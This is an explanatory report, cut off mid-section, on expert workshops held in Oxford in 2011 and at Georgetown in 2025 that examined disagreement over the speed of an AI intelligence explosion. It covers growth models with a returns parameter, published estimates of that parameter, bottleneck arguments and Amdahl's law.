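# Expert workshops on the intelligence explosion: how they draw out and judge disagreement about takeoff speed

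## What do experts disagree about when they disagree about takeoff speed?

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems build better AI systems, which do the same in turn, so that capability rises very quickly. Researchers disagree about whether this will happen and how long it would take. Since about 2009, some of them have met in small, often private workshops to work through the disagreement. Two of these workshops are well documented: one in Oxford in January 2011, and one that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025.

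### Good's argument and the basic terms

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

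Good's argument shows that a better machine is possible, but not how much better it would be, how long it would take to design, or whether the next improvement would be harder to find than the last. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good also assumed, without saying so, that the step repeats, with each system better than its predecessor at AI research in particular. Most of the later dispute is about what happens as the step repeats.

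Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. AI research automation is any use of AI that speeds up the work of improving AI, even a programmer's use of a coding assistant. It is "full" when AI drives the whole process. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of the Georgetown workshop, uses "AI research automation" in this broad sense.

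A bottleneck is a step that limits the pace of the whole process because nobody can speed it up. Suppose an experiment takes a week to program and a month to run. An AI system that writes the program in a minute shortens the project from about five weeks to about four, and writing it even faster would save almost no more time.

The two main camps disagree largely about bottlenecks. The fast camp expects automated AI research to compound quickly and lead to far more capable systems, while the slow camp expects bottlenecks or diminishing returns to keep progress gradual or make it level off. Toner and colleagues report that participants with strong opinions at the Georgetown workshop tended to fall into one camp or the other.

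Some of the disagreement is only about words. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that people use "recursive self-improvement", roughly the process behind an intelligence explosion, in conflicting senses. Some use it for any feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development that runs without humans. Ord applies it even where people still do almost all of the work, and in that sense it is already happening. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, which it says has not happened yet.

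### Four questions that run together

Even with the words settled, "Will takeoff be fast?" can stand for several questions:

- When will AI reach roughly human-level ability?
- Will AI of that level speed up AI research?
- How fast will the speed-up go?
- How soon will the world outside the laboratories feel it?

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI improves after reaching human level, which is a separate question from when it gets there. One person may expect human-level AI within a year and then two decades of gradual progress, because every further gain will need larger experiments, while another may expect it in 2050 and think the later progress will take months. The two forecasts are still somewhat connected. Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the sooner full automation arrives, the more room AI software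 will still have to improve, which makes an explosion more likely.

Experts disagree much less about whether AI speeds up AI research at all than about whether each speed-up is enough to produce the next. AI research is already partly automated, since AI systems write most of the code inside the leading AI companies. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, a post for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) describe sceptics of an explosion who agree that a large force of automated researchers would make progress faster. These sceptics expect an obstacle, such as the growing difficulty of finding new algorithms or a shortage of computing hardware ("compute"), to stop the feedback loop before it runs away.

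Effects outside AI laboratories may come well after progress speeds up inside them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) allows that even AI systems better than people at everything might not greatly accelerate technology in general, because scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval all take time. AI could also improve unevenly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates "narrow" from "broad" capabilities to cover the case where systems get better at benchmarks of AI research without getting better at other economically valuable work.

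A calm economy is hard to interpret. People who expect a slow takeoff can take it as confirmation, but it would also fit a scenario that Toner and colleagues describe, in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret inside companies and outsiders see little until the resulting systems begin to operate in the world.

### Why the speed matters

A developer a few months behind the leader has systems nearly as good as the leader's if takeoff is slow, but may have much less capable ones if it is fast. Ord expects this wider gap to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Chan and colleagues extend the point to governments, arguing that states, companies and the separate branches of a government can check one another only while none is far more capable than the rest. They acknowledge that the spread of technology to rivals and gains that favour defence over attack can help preserve these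 checks.

Speed also determines how long people have to react. With gradual progress, society encounters moderately powerful systems first and can learn from the harm they do. Ord argues that larger jumps between successive models would remove that opportunity. Not all protective measures would accelerate at the same rate as the dangers. In computer security, attack and defence are both largely digital and might keep pace with each other. Chan and colleagues observe that in biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

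### A model with one parameter

Economists who study takeoff speed have borrowed a model of how research effort turns into technological progress. Its central quantity is the returns parameter, *r*, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of useful work AI systems do with a given amount of compute.

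Suppose AI does all the research, the hardware is fixed, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4 months. The same computers can then run twice as many automated researchers, but the next doubling needs more work because the easiest ideas are gone. By the definition of *r*, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of efficiency, so the effort needed for each new doubling grows by the same factor. Twice as many researchers share the work, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the one before.

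| Value of *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | about 5 days | about 13 months |
| 1 | the same | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.5 | 2 times | about 171 years | about 341 years |

When *r* is above 1, the automated workforce grows fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty of research, so progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, the rising difficulty outweighs the growth in the workforce, and progress slows toward zero. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential at a constant rate.

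The three cases look much alike at the start. After eight months, efficiency has risen about sixfold if *r* is 2, fourfold if it is 1 and threefold if it is 0.5. The leader's advantage over a rival on the same path three months behind also depends on *r*. If *r* is 2, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as efficient as the rival's in month 3 and about 8 times as efficient in month 12. If *r* is 1, the ratio stays at 1.7, and if *r* is 0.5, it shrinks to 1.2 by month 12.

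### What the model leaves out

The simple model ignores researchers' need for compute to run experiments as well as AI systems. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the possibility of an explosion depends heavily on whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments. If it can easily, an explosion with fixed hardware looks at least possible. If it cannot, an explosion requires returns so strong that a constant number of human researchers could have produced one unaided, which hardly anyone believes. Small experiments might be able to replace large ones, though Chan and colleagues judge the evidence mixed. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted certain properties of its GPT-4 model from experiments with less than a thousandth of the compute.

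The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to train a model. In the example with *r* at 2, the tenth doubling takes about five days, but Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the generation time, and proves that growth cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Even if it doesn't, progress could still be faster than exponential. Eth and Davidson expect long training runs to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next run.

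The arithmetic above also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research in a month. In practice, researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results. If doubling the workforce raised its output by only about 40 percent, ten doublings with *r* at 2 would take about 21 months instead of 13. So even an exact measurement of *r* would show only whether progress accelerates in the model, not how fast.

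Another question is whether AI researchers grow in number, intelligence or both. In the model, they become more numerous but not more intelligent. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the standard approach implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord calls the growth in numbers a "labour explosion" and regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on raising their intelligence. Ho and Whitfill are less sure which way accounting for intelligence would shift the result, because intelligence may matter far more to research than numbers do but may also have grown much more slowly than efficiency.

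Other omissions make the model too cautious. It holds hardware fixed, and it leaves out the additional research that a richer economy can pay for. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of feedback. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors are together enough for simulated growth to become infinite within six years. Real growth would not get that far, because physical limits must eventually pull *r* below 1, but nobody knows how far above human level those limits lie.

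### Published estimates of *r*

Nobody can yet observe *r* in a laboratory where AI does all the research, so economists estimate it from past human research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli's calculation from October 2026 shows the basic method. The efficiency of AI on fixed tasks has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and research staff at the leading laboratories by a factor of about 2.4. Taking logarithms gives growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives an *r* of 1.07.

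Eth and Davidson drew on a wider range of fields. They collected central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, then adjusted upward for improvements that those figures leave out, such as better use of a model after its initial training. Their best guess was between 1 and 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had ever more compute, and researchers with fixed hardware would not. Tadepalli's comparison of the literature also includes an estimate from chess programs by Erdil and colleagues (2024) and one from computer vision by Davidson and Houlden (2025).

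| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none given | 1–4; 0.5–2 with fixed hardware |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

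The ranges are not directly comparable, since some are statistical intervals and Eth and Davidson's are judgments. Still, most of them include 1, the value that separates accelerating progress from progress that fizzles out. In the worked example, ten doublings take a little under a year at the top of Tadepalli's interval and about 1,200 years at the bottom.

The inputs to these estimates are also weak. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers to approximate research effort in each field, and they warn that this misses ideas that cross between fields, such as the computer vision technique that language models rely on. Compute grew quickly throughout the period, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from hardware, which would make the true *r* lower. Most estimates also measure how efficiently models are trained, but the size of an automated workforce depends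 on how efficiently they run. Tadepalli tried to correct for this, but the resulting figure relies partly on data about training because the direct evidence covers few models and a short time.

Ho and Whitfill's paper can support either the fast view or the slow view, depending on how one treats compute. Chan and colleagues used averages from its results to calculate that, if *r* stayed constant and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Ho and Whitfill also considered a case in which compute accounts for two thirds of the contribution to research. In that case, holding compute fixed cuts the effective returns to a third of their original value, and all the paper's estimates fall below 1.

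Tadepalli's model goes somewhat beyond a single *r*. In it, an explosion requires AI both to become cheaper to run and to take over new research tasks quickly enough, and neither can make up for the other. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations draw on ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and the model leaves out bottlenecks in training and experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues roughly judge that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, but seems to be getting stronger. In a note on that work, METR adds that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

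### How a workshop differs from other ways of asking experts

Because the measurements are this loose, forecasts of takeoff speed rely heavily on judgment, and researchers can collect experts' judgments in several ways. In a survey, many people answer the same questions separately. The organisers can count and average the replies, but respondents usually can't ask whether "takeoff" means events inside a laboratory or in the wider economy. In a public debate, speakers defend positions in front of an audience, so they have reason to look certain and little reason to concede a point.

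The paper by Chan and colleagues works somewhat like a signed statement, which records only what all its signatories will accept. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They agree that automating AI research might soon trigger an intelligence explosion, but the paper doesn't show how likely each of them thinks that is.

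A workshop gives a small, invited group time to question one another. The Georgetown meeting lasted a day and a half and brought together people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants can ask what a colleague means by "fast", discover that they were answering different questions, and change their minds without an audience. Because the Georgetown meeting was private, outsiders know the discussion mainly through the report that the organisers and their co-authors wrote afterwards.

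## What happened at the 2011 Oxford workshop?

The Oxford workshop was a one-day discussion of an unfinished book about the intelligence explosion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford University research centre that hosted the workshop. On Monday 17 January 2011, participants met in the boardroom of the Ashmolean Museum and spent about six hours discussing part of the manuscript.

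### Six hours on a manuscript

The workshop came at the end of a four-day conference on consciousness and intelligence. Sunday's talks had been about the future of AI. Bostrom spoke about the problem of controlling a superintelligent system. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied risks from advanced AI, explained why making such a system friendly is not simple. The neuroscientist Demis Hassabis, who went on to lead Google DeepMind, also spoke.

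Monday was mostly discussion, and participants had to read about 125 pages of Bostrom's draft beforehand. Each of the four 90-minute sessions, "Leadup", "Powers", "Dynamics" and "Default Outcomes", began with about ten minutes of remarks. The programme gives only these titles, but they suggest that the sessions covered, in order, how the world gets to human-level AI, what more capable systems could do, how the change would unfold, and how it would end if nobody steered it. Takeoff speed probably came up mostly under "Dynamics".

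Giving everyone the same draft to read saves a group time on definitions, but it also means that everyone starts from the host's account of the problem. Bostrom leaned toward a fast takeoff, judging by an abstract he wrote that month with Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute. Salamon and Bostrom (2011) acknowledged that "the unknowns are large", but gave four reasons to think that progress beyond human-level AI might be fairly rapid, beginning with the speed at which software can run. If the draft made the same case, it did not persuade everyone, as some participants still expected a slow takeoff.

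Bostrom published the book three years later, in 2014, as *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky had still referred to it as forthcoming in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Its chapters on the "kinetics" of an intelligence explosion, on "cognitive superpowers" and on whether the default outcome is doom correspond closely to three of the four sessions. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel called the book "celebrated" in a 2015 essay also titled *Superintelligence*, and summarised its case as a warning that advanced AI might threaten human existence and a call for governments to regulate AI development heavily.

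There is much less record of the discussion itself. The Future of Humanity Institute's conference page has videos of the weekend's talks, a press release, a conference report and poll results, but no transcript of Monday's sessions. Outsiders know about the disagreement at the workshop mainly from one email.

### Sandberg's message

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the institute, sent the email on 19 January to extropy-chat, a mailing list for futurists. Two months later, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel quoted a long passage from it and replied in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011).

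Sandberg was struck by "how confident some people were about the speed of recursive self-improvement". Some participants thought it would be fast compared with the time society needs to adapt, so the first project to achieve it would win everything. Others thought it would be slow enough for several superintelligent systems to emerge. He saw this disagreement as the root of many other questions, including how much it matters whether an AI is friendly.

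This is thin evidence. Sandberg wrote "some people" and gave no numbers, so the confident participants could have been most of the attendees or only three or four people. In the quoted passage, he described people as sure of opposite answers, but he did not say their arguments were weak.

He was also describing several processes at once, because he included the self-improvement of "AIs, brain emulation collectives or economies". An AI that rewrites its own code may be limited by how hard that code is to improve. A collective of brain emulations, which are detailed computer simulations of human brains, could grow only as fast as somebody supplied computers to run them on. An economy has to build factories and power stations to grow. Two participants could have been sure of opposite answers partly because they had different processes in mind.

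The participants also had no accepted model to argue over, of the kind economists now have with *r*. Even in 2013, Yudkowsky endorsed Sandberg's earlier observation that researchers had proposed formulas for sudden speed-ups in economic or technological growth but had made very little attempt to treat Good's intelligence explosion formally.

Sandberg asked the mailing list what would most limit the speed at which intelligence can amplify itself. He suggested seven factors:

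1. the rate of economic growth
2. the availability of investment
3. the gathering of empirical information, through experiments or interaction with an environment
4. the complexity of software
5. the hardware that AI demands, compared with the hardware available
6. bandwidth, or how much data can move at once
7. delays due to the speed of light

He added that people could think of many more, and asked how anyone could find out which of them mattered most.

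Sandberg had already argued that the choice of bottleneck matters. He and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute gave a talk on this in October 2010, which he summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If a shortage of hardware is the last obstacle to human-level AI, the first such system will appear as soon as somebody can afford a big enough computer, and there will be little computing power left to run more copies. At first, the explosion can then go no faster than hardware grows.

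If computers are powerful enough years before researchers have the right ideas, there will be a "hardware overhang" when the ideas come, meaning enough spare computing power to run many copies of the new system at once, or much faster versions of it. Takeoff could then be very sudden. Sandberg and Shulman concluded that an early transition would probably be gradual and a late one sharp, and that it was hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth one.

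If the workshop had taken up this argument, people with opposite forecasts could have examined the narrower question of whether hardware or software would be the last thing missing. Even that question is hard to answer. Sandberg noted that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without an equally radical improvement in AI, which he took as a sign that ideas were the scarcer input. But he also found that better hardware had clearly helped in some fields, such as chess and computer vision.

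### The poll on the day before

On Sunday 16 January, the day before the workshop, the organisers gave the wider conference audience a one-off questionnaire. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 completed forms and a response rate of about 41 percent, which implies that roughly 85 people could have answered.

For the main question, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe stopped progress. The term meant a system that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills.

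| Chance of human-level AI | Earliest answer | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90% | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

The last column leaves out people who answered "never". Two respondents implied that human-level AI was impossible, and three more put the chance that it would ever arrive between 50 and 90 percent.

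Respondents put most weight on the consequences being "extremely good" or "extremely bad". Many individuals gave both outcomes a high probability, so the audience had not split into optimists and pessimists. Respondents disagreed about what the first human-level system would look like. Of the 32 who answered, 8 expected something very close to a biological brain, 12 something substantially inspired by one, and 12 something completely artificial.

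Sandberg and Bostrom found no strong link between respondents' views and their academic field. But the poll included only six philosophers, eight AI and robotics researchers and eight other computer scientists and engineers, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The comparisons they list cover the likely developer, the consequences, the type of AI, the respondents' expertise and one short-term forecast, but not the dates.

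That forecast concerned Watson, an IBM computer about to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!* against its human champions. The median respondent gave Watson a 64.5 percent chance, and a month later it won. One event cannot show whether people's confidence generally matches how often they are right.

None of the eight questions was about how fast AI would improve after reaching human level, so nobody measured the disagreement that Sandberg noticed the next day. The organisers could have used the same format to ask how many years after human-level AI there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of systems far beyond it. The closest question was a free-text one about milestones that would put human-level AI within five years. One respondent answered "An AI that is a human level AI researcher", which hints at a feedback loop but doesn't indicate how fast AI would then improve.

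The dates participants gave can't substitute for the missing answers about takeoff speed, because researchers disagree about what an early or late date implies. Sandberg and Shulman argue that later arrival makes takeoff more sudden, while Eth and Davidson argue that earlier arrival makes an explosion more likely, so a participant who wrote 2080 could have held either view.

The organisers warned that the audience was self-selected and included visiting groups whose members probably thought alike. Sandberg wrote in his blog post *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011) that the poll "doesn't prove anything in particular".

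### Loosemore and Goertzel's reply

Loosemore and Goertzel, who were both working on general AI, saw Sandberg's list as a convenient summary of the case against an intelligence explosion. They took the factors one at a time, argued that none was likely to be a serious obstacle, and concluded that an explosion was very likely once a suitable AI existed.

Sandberg had asked what would limit the *speed* of an explosion, whereas they mainly argued that there would be one. They defined the explosion as beginning when an AI able to understand its own design "turns up for work" at an AI laboratory, and ending when AI is something like 100 or 1,000 times as intelligent as a human. They wrote that even if this took a century, it would be "an explosion of sorts".

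Loosemore and Goertzel also compared a first system that takes five years to double its intelligence with one that takes two months. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so at a constant pace the first system would need 50 years and the second 20 months. They thought a fairly minor difference in the underlying process could separate the two cases, and both count as explosions in their sense. Yet the workshop was divided over exactly this difference in speed. Rivals would have time to catch up and governments would have time to pass laws in 50 years, but perhaps neither would in 20 months.

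Their answer on money has held up best. In response to Sandberg's first two factors, economic growth and investment, they argued that a convincing prototype would attract funding in any economic climate, from companies expecting profits and governments afraid of falling behind. They described investment in general AI in 2011 as noticeably weak, but it has since become enormous. Their answers on experiments, software and hardware are less secure.

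#### Experiments

An AI needs information about the world to improve itself, so slow experiments could limit its progress. Loosemore and Goertzel replied that research today is limited by a shortage of scientists. Companies complain that good researchers are scarce and expensive, not that physical processes are too slow. They argued that it would be a strange coincidence if science had run out of talent at the same moment that experiments reached their maximum speed, so experiments must still be able to go faster.

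Even if that is true, it may not help much, because a minor limit today can become the main one when everything else speeds up. If a project needs nine months of thinking and one month of experiments, thinking a thousand times faster makes the whole project only about ten times as fast.

To get the full thousandfold gain, the AI would also have to shorten the experiments a thousandfold. Loosemore and Goertzel thought it might do much of this by replacing slow experiments with clever small ones or by using nanotechnology. That can't be ruled out, but they did not estimate how much time this would save, and they admitted having no solid basis for saying where the limits are. In their closing pages, they pictured a thousand years of science arriving in one year, but they did so by assuming that the speed of physical experiments "did not become a significant factor", which is what their answer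 was supposed to show.

They also relied on physics, which sets no known limit on the speed of experiments anywhere near current practice. But distant limits do not guarantee fast progress toward them. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* points out that diminishing returns or regulation could slow AI long before physics does. The underlying question is how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's economic model still depended on the answer in 2025.

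#### Software

Loosemore and Goertzel expected an AI with full knowledge of its own code to be better than human programmers at improving it. But they did not want to depend on that, since the software might be so complicated that even the AI would struggle. In that case, they wrote, the AI could leave its software alone and build faster hardware. The same mind running a thousand times faster would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

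They used this fallback repeatedly. They argued that bandwidth limits would not matter at first, because the AI could raise its clock speed a long way before reaching them. The speed of light would not matter at first either, because signals in the brain travel so slowly that the same design in silicon could run perhaps a thousand times faster. Three of the seven answers therefore assume that the AI will be able to run much faster when it needs to.

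Loosemore and Goertzel acknowledged that an AI moving to faster hardware would need to set up a laboratory and run experiments, some of which might be slow. The answer on software therefore raises the problem of experiments again. In a discussion of the article on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the AI would have only its present intelligence to design the faster chips. The reader added that humans are already in that position, and nobody calls their progress an explosion.

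Another reader pointed out that designing chips involves problems such as finding the shortest route through many points. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every large case of these problems quickly. If so, each generation of hardware might help less in designing the next. The reader had come to think this barrier was less serious than it first looked, but still thought it was not enough to say that better hardware would deal with the complexity of software.

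The comparison with the brain has a further weakness. Silicon can carry signals faster than neurons, but the first human-level AI may still have no room to speed up. It will already be running on electronic chips, and if it needs all the power of a very large computer just to think at human pace, its designers will have used up silicon's advantage. The argument works best for a brain-like system on modest hardware, and the poll had found no agreement that the first system would be brain-like.

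#### Hardware

Loosemore and Goertzel considered the case in which the first system needs a supercomputer. They argued that much of the power of an explosion comes from copying. Human experts take decades to train, but an AI that had mastered a field could become a team of experts as soon as there were machines to run the copies on. The world might build hundreds of supercomputers with a massive effort, but not a million within a couple of years. They concluded that a need for such machines would only "dampen the initial stages", since hardware would get cheaper and the growing population of AIs would help to improve it.

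This is a reasonable argument that an explosion would eventually happen, but hardware still matters to its speed. In Sandberg and Shulman's hardware-limited case, the same premise leads to a gradual takeoff. If hardware kept doubling every two years, as it did for much of the computer age, a thousandfold increase would take about 20 years. AI researchers would presumably shorten that, but each round of improvement would still involve designing chips, building or refitting factories and installing the results. Ord has since shown how strongly the speed of takeoff depends on the length of each round. If the initial stage lasted ten years, many of the people who told the workshop to expect a slow takeoff would have been right.

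### Uncertain, yet very likely

Before answering the objections, Loosemore and Goertzel warned that an intelligence explosion would involve so many interacting factors that nobody could reach a reliable conclusion about it. The least expected factor might turn out to be the bottleneck or the trigger. They called this "an irreducible uncertainty" and advised against conclusions "that seem too firm". By the end of the article, however, they concluded that the step from a human-level AI that understands itself to an intelligence explosion "should not presently be a subject of serious doubt".

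The two statements are partly compatible. Loosemore and Goertzel assumed that an AI able to compete with the best human researchers already existed, and left aside whether anyone could build it. They also allowed the explosion to take a century. Under those assumptions, a person could be quite sure that AI would end up far beyond human level while having no idea how or how fast it would get there.

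But if an unforeseen factor could be the bottleneck, answering a list of foreseen ones cannot remove serious doubt, and Sandberg had said that his list was incomplete. Loosemore and Goertzel concluded that there was no good reason to believe an explosion would fail to follow, which is a weaker claim than saying there is strong reason to expect one.

The article answers Sandberg's seven factors under six headings. Suppose each of the six answers had a 90 percent chance of being right, and a single wrong answer would be enough to prevent an explosion. If the answers were independent, the chance that all six were right would be only about 53 percent. Since several of them depend on faster hardware, they would tend to succeed or fail together, which could raise that chance to as much as 90 percent. Some failures would also only slow an explosion, not prevent it. "More likely than not" is therefore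 a defensible conclusion given the article's assumptions, but "no serious doubt" is too strong. The article supports hardly any conclusion about takeoff speed.

The futurist Peter Bishop took a similar view in a commentary printed with Loosemore and Goertzel's 2012 book chapter, a later version of the article. He wrote, "Development? Probably. Explosive development? Who knows?" Bishop also questioned the one condition Loosemore and Goertzel considered essential, that the AI must understand its own design. People might create an intelligent machine without understanding how it works, for example by training a large neural network, and the machine might not understand itself any better.

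Developers have since built the leading AI systems in much the way Bishop described. This makes the article's picture of an AI reading and rewriting its own design less plausible, but it doesn't clearly favour the view that takeoff will be slow. Human researchers improve neural networks by finding better training methods, without understanding everything inside the networks, and AI systems can help in the same way.

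### The workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit

Later in 2011, the Singularity Institute held its own workshop in the two days after its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Participants considered whether humanity should speed up the technology needed for whole brain emulation, in the hope that emulations would arrive before AI built from scratch.

According to the institute's short report, the participants put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14 percent if AI built from scratch came first. They still advised against speeding up emulation. Their deciding reason was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner, and they thought an earlier arrival made a good outcome less likely.

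The Summit group put a probability on an outcome and agreed on a recommendation, neither of which the Oxford workshop did, as far as its published record shows. The report presented the recommendation as the group's "current collective best guess" and acknowledged "many shortcomings in the design of this expert elicitation", meaning the procedure for drawing out the participants' judgments. A collective best guess is more useful for making a decision than Sandberg's impression that the Oxford participants were divided. But it doesn't show how far apart the participants were, which is the only thing Sandberg's email conveys.

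## What did the 2025 Georgetown workshop find?

The Georgetown workshop ended without agreement on whether automated AI research will make progress accelerate or level off. Its organisers concluded that new evidence might not settle the question in advance, because people on each side can explain away results they did not expect. Participants did broadly agree that an intelligence explosion is possible and worth preparing for now. Public accounts of the workshop come from *When AI Builds AI*, which Helen Toner and colleagues published in January 2026, and from later remarks by Toner, CSET's interim executive director and a former OpenAI board member.

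### A day and a half behind closed doors

The Georgetown organisers planned their meeting around the disagreement about speed, which came up at Oxford during discussion of a book. They brought together AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters to work out how AI can contribute to AI research, think through the courses that automation might take, identify indicators that would distinguish them, and consider what policies might be needed. The group drew up and ranked a long list of indicators. Toner and colleagues published a selection without the rankings, and they mention no poll on how likely an intelligence explosion is or when it might start.

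The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Toner made one exception, naming four participants in *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded in February 2026. The first session was about how AI companies already use AI in their own research, with presentations by people who do this work. Before the first break, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project (a forecasting group) began to argue. They stayed and kept arguing when everyone else got up for coffee, which Toner called "exactly what we were looking for".

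Toner and colleagues cite two widely read works from that spring as examples of the fast and slow views. In *AI 2027*, which Larsen co-wrote, automated AI research quickly produces superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

Fourteen people signed the report. Six of them organised the workshop, led the drafting or did both: Toner, Kendrea Beers, Colin Shea-Blymyer and Evelyn Yee of CSET; Steve Newman of the Golden Gate Institute for AI; and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. The other eight include Greenblatt, Larsen, Stephanie Ballard of Microsoft and Kathleen Fisher, a former office director at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The authors also thank six participants, including Carlini and Kapoor, for contributing greatly to the discussion,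 and say the six were unable to take part in the writing.

That makes 20 names, but Toner and colleagues do not say how many people attended or give any vote counts. When they write that "some" participants held a view, a reader cannot tell whether that means three people or half of those present.

### Four pictures of research automation

Toner and colleagues report that participants easily talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. If someone points out that AI now writes most of the code at a leading company, one listener may conclude that an explosion has begun, another that the company has sped up one step among many, and a third that programmers have once again been given better tools. They could argue at length while agreeing on how much of the code AI writes. To show the differences, Toner and colleagues describe four pictures.

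#### A multiplier that explodes or fizzles

In the exploding version of the "productivity multiplier", AI at first does a small part of the research and raises productivity by perhaps 20 percent. More capable systems then take over harder tasks, and productivity grows to 10, then 100, then 1,000 times what people could achieve alone. Some tasks remain hard to automate for a while, but progress is by then so fast that AI can soon do them too. In the end, people hardly take part in the research or understand it.

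In the fizzling version, AI also takes over more and more of the work, but the research yields too little to drive the next round of improvement. Capabilities level off fairly early even as automation continues. The two versions differ roughly in whether the returns parameter is above or below 1, and Toner and colleagues refer readers to Eth and Davidson for the details. So two people can agree that AI will do nearly all AI research and still expect opposite outcomes.

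#### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, from computer science, gives the speedup of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest stays at its old pace, the whole process goes 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

In the earlier example of a project with nine months of thinking and one month of experiments, AI could speed up the thinking, which is 90 percent of the work. Even if the thinking became instantaneous, the project would go only 10 times faster.

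| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share goes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster overall | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Toner and colleagues use this law to describe a scenario in which AI writes code and runs experiments but cannot devise whole new research programmes or operate data centres. Those activities slow everything else, so research goes only somewhat faster, at a pace people can manage, and they stay closely involved. On the podcast, Toner imagined the best human researchers each directing a fleet of AI researchers. She said the massive feedback loop does not start if every result has to come back to a person to digest and think through.

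The same arithmetic applies to the exploding multiplier. If automated work takes no time, a 20 percent boost means AI does about 17 percent of the work. A tenfold boost requires 90 percent, a hundredfold boost 99 percent, and a thousandfold boost 99.9 percent. People who picture an explosion expect the human share to keep shrinking in this way, while those who picture Amdahl's law think it will stop shrinking.

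#### The expanding pie

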